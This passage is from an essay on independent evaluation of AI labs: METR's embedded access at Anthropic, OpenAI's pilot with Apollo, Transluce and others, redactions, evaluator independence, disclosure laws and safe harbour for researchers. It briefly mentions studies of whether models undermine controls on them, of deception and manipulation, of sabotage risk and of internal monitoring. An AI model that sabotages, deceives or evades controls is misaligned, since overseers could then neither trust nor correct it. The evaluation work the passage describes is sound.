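Labs have real reason to fear leaks, even if the fear can also serve as an excuse. An evaluator who works at several labs learns things at each one that the others would pay to know, much like an engineer who changes jobs. METR guards against leaks with six levels of confidentiality, and it uses codenames for unreleased models, which only the researchers directly involved discuss (METR, 2026). Even so, METR's *Updates* mentions two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public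 models. METR believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive.

### What deep access has produced

Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it explained that it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help malicious users and some, such as details of computing and training, was commercially sensitive. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that six METR staff would take part and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions.

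The first large result, METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, came out on November 5. METR's staff spent eleven weeks on it, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

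METR published its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR had the right to say that cuts had happened and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but cannot check METR's reasoning.

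METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In August, Anthropic had published a report on the risks of its models, and METR could read a longer private version. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic described this estimate as more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators.

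The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, but "not yet" sounds more reassuring than "about two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Nobody could have learned this from the public report or by testing the model. In May, METR (2026) had already found that the same part of an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey.

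One employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, both safety organisations, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring. METR published a report on the work in October.

OpenAI began a broader trial in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published by OpenAI, names four participants: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Six people from Apollo are to spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the controls on them. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, says it agreed to spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

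Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described OpenAI's trial as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of organisations and noted that OpenAI was acting voluntarily, but agreed that the trial fell short of Altman's promise.

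Apollo had negotiated the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). By early December, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the trial and that Apollo might be unable to determine whether the models could act against their users, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). If Apollo eventually finds no problems, readers will know from this disclosure that limited access may have caused it to miss some.

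### How an evaluator could solve Arrow's problem

The public is in a similar position to Arrow's buyer, who cannot value information without seeing it. If a lab publishes its safety evidence so that people can judge it, rivals see it too. The lab can instead show the evidence to a confidential evaluator, who promises not to pass it on and publishes a verdict. The public then learns whether the lab's claims hold up without competitors learning much about how to train a better model.

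An evaluator can also judge whether a lab's redactions are reasonable. METR's work at Anthropic is a rough example. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of a report on the danger of its model sabotaging people's work, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered the redactions as well as the argument.

The arrangement works only if the evaluator would publish bad news, and an evaluator who needs the lab's permission to keep working has a reason not to. In its report on the four companies, METR said that it depends on good relations with them, so it pushed back only on redactions that seemed important. It also said that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, which are easier to trust because it disclosed these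 compromises.

The four companies had no right to approve the final report, which was an improvement on some earlier agreements. But any of them could have left silently before approving the use of its non-public information. If ten labs agree to an assessment, the evaluator finds serious faults at three, and those three leave silently, the public sees only seven favourable reports. The right to leave does much less damage if the evaluator can name every lab that started, because readers will then wonder why three left.

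More than 100 researchers and others signed a letter on these problems in September 2026. The letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. It says they should not do other significant business with the companies they assess or accept payment that depends on their findings. It also asks each lab to admit several organisations and let them report where they disagree, which would make it harder for a lab to rely on one friendly evaluator.

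The rule about other business could exclude some large firms. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture, which helps companies and governments adopt AI. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that there was no settled way to fund independent evaluation and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it does not need the labs' money, but it still needs their cooperation.

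Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that even the Forum's more detailed standard leaves large gaps. He says its employment check misses recent jobs and pending offers, and that it allows an evaluator's donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He also says it cannot stop evaluators from softening a report in the hope of being invited back. This last problem is the hardest to fix with better disclosure, because an evaluator can declare every payment and still worry about losing future access.

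Someone other than the lab could choose the evaluator, or the law could guarantee access. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that overlooked a serious risk might have to pay for the damage, so it would want an accurate assessment. This is a better incentive than an evaluator's hope of another contract, but it weakens for the worst disasters. Insurers have little data on them, and an insurer whose policy pays at most $1 billion loses the same amount whether the damage is $2 billion or $200 billion.

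### What disclosure laws require

California and the European Union require some disclosure, but both exempt trade secrets. Neither requires developers to publish weights, so the theoretical danger that compulsory openness will raise prices applies only weakly to their rules.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a new frontier model, summarise their risk assessments and outside evaluators' role in them. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state and regularly send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law does not require them to hire an outside evaluator.

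A company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, public safety or security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This is a sensible compromise, because investigators could later check whether the company had hidden an embarrassing test result by calling it a trade secret. Meanwhile, readers have to trust the company's explanation, and the incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law.

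The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data and give regulators more detailed documentation on request. Regulators must keep trade secrets confidential. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can comply. For the most capable models, it calls for independent outside evaluation unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. Companies send their full safety reports to the EU's AI Office. They publish summaries only where needed to assess or reduce risk, and can leave out sensitive commercial information.

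In both systems, especially Europe's, part of the officials' role is therefore to read company material in confidence. Unlike METR, they don't need an invitation from the company. But they may have fewer specialists and publish less of what they learn.

Some companies signed the EU code, but Meta refused. Those that signed scored slightly higher in the Transparency Index than those that did not, mostly because they said more about how people may use their models. This is weak evidence that the code works, since companies already willing to disclose more may also have been more willing to sign.

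The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) describes Anthropic's confidential draft of a US national law, which Politico published on October 16. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by persuading a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Leaving evaluators unlicensed would let small research groups do the work, but it would also make it easier for a lab to choose an undemanding evaluator. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. If a national law replaced SB 53 with weaker disclosure rules, outsiders would have less information.

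### Protecting independent researchers

Researchers without an agreement with a lab may break its terms of service when they look for dangerous behaviour, because this often means trying to get past a model's safeguards, which many companies forbid. The lab could then close their accounts or threaten to sue. Most labs probably would not sue an academic, but the risk may still deter young researchers.

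In March 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbour", in which companies would promise not to sue people or suspend their accounts for doing research in good faith and following rules for reporting flaws. More than 350 people signed a letter supporting the idea. The promise not to suspend accounts is harder to keep, because a criminal who gets caught can claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting independent bodies such as universities vouch for researchers, so that labs would not decide alone whose work deserved protection.

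The EU code offers similar protection to independent evaluators of the most capable models. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise not to retaliate against evaluators in court or by technical means for testing the models or publishing the results. Evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service or endanger the public. They must also follow the company's procedure for disclosing flaws, which can normally delay publication by no more than 30 working days. This limit is much clearer than a general promise of editorial independence because everyone can see when the company's control ends.

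American law gives outside researchers less protection. In October 2024 the US government refused to exempt AI safety research from a copyright rule against breaking digital locks, mainly because the obstacles researchers described came from companies' control over their platforms rather than from the rule. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report dangers, but not outsiders who test a model through an API. Embedded evaluators might not be covered either, because they work for another organisation.

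Open weights remove most of these risks, because researchers don't need an account that the developer could suspend. But research on open models may not apply to the stronger models that labs keep closed.

### The unpublished American framework

The US government has also made outside scrutiny harder by refusing to publish its framework for testing powerful models before release. Officials told a handful of technology companies that the framework would stay private, according to Semafor. AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says that only participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, would know the details. Smaller companies and open-source developers mostly did not know what the framework contained, and some in the industry worried that firms would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued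 to obtain the framework and the legal reasoning behind it, Semafor reported.

The Next Web reports that officials first considered a compulsory 90-day review, then replaced it with a voluntary 30-day one, and finally declined to publish the terms.

The government has good reasons to keep parts of its testing programme secret. If developers knew the exact questions, they could train their models to pass, and a detailed list of dangerous abilities might help attackers. But the government could hide the questions and still publish which models it reviews, what kinds of ability it tests and what happens when a model fails. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether a reviewed model passed a demanding test, or whether officials treated one company more gently than another.
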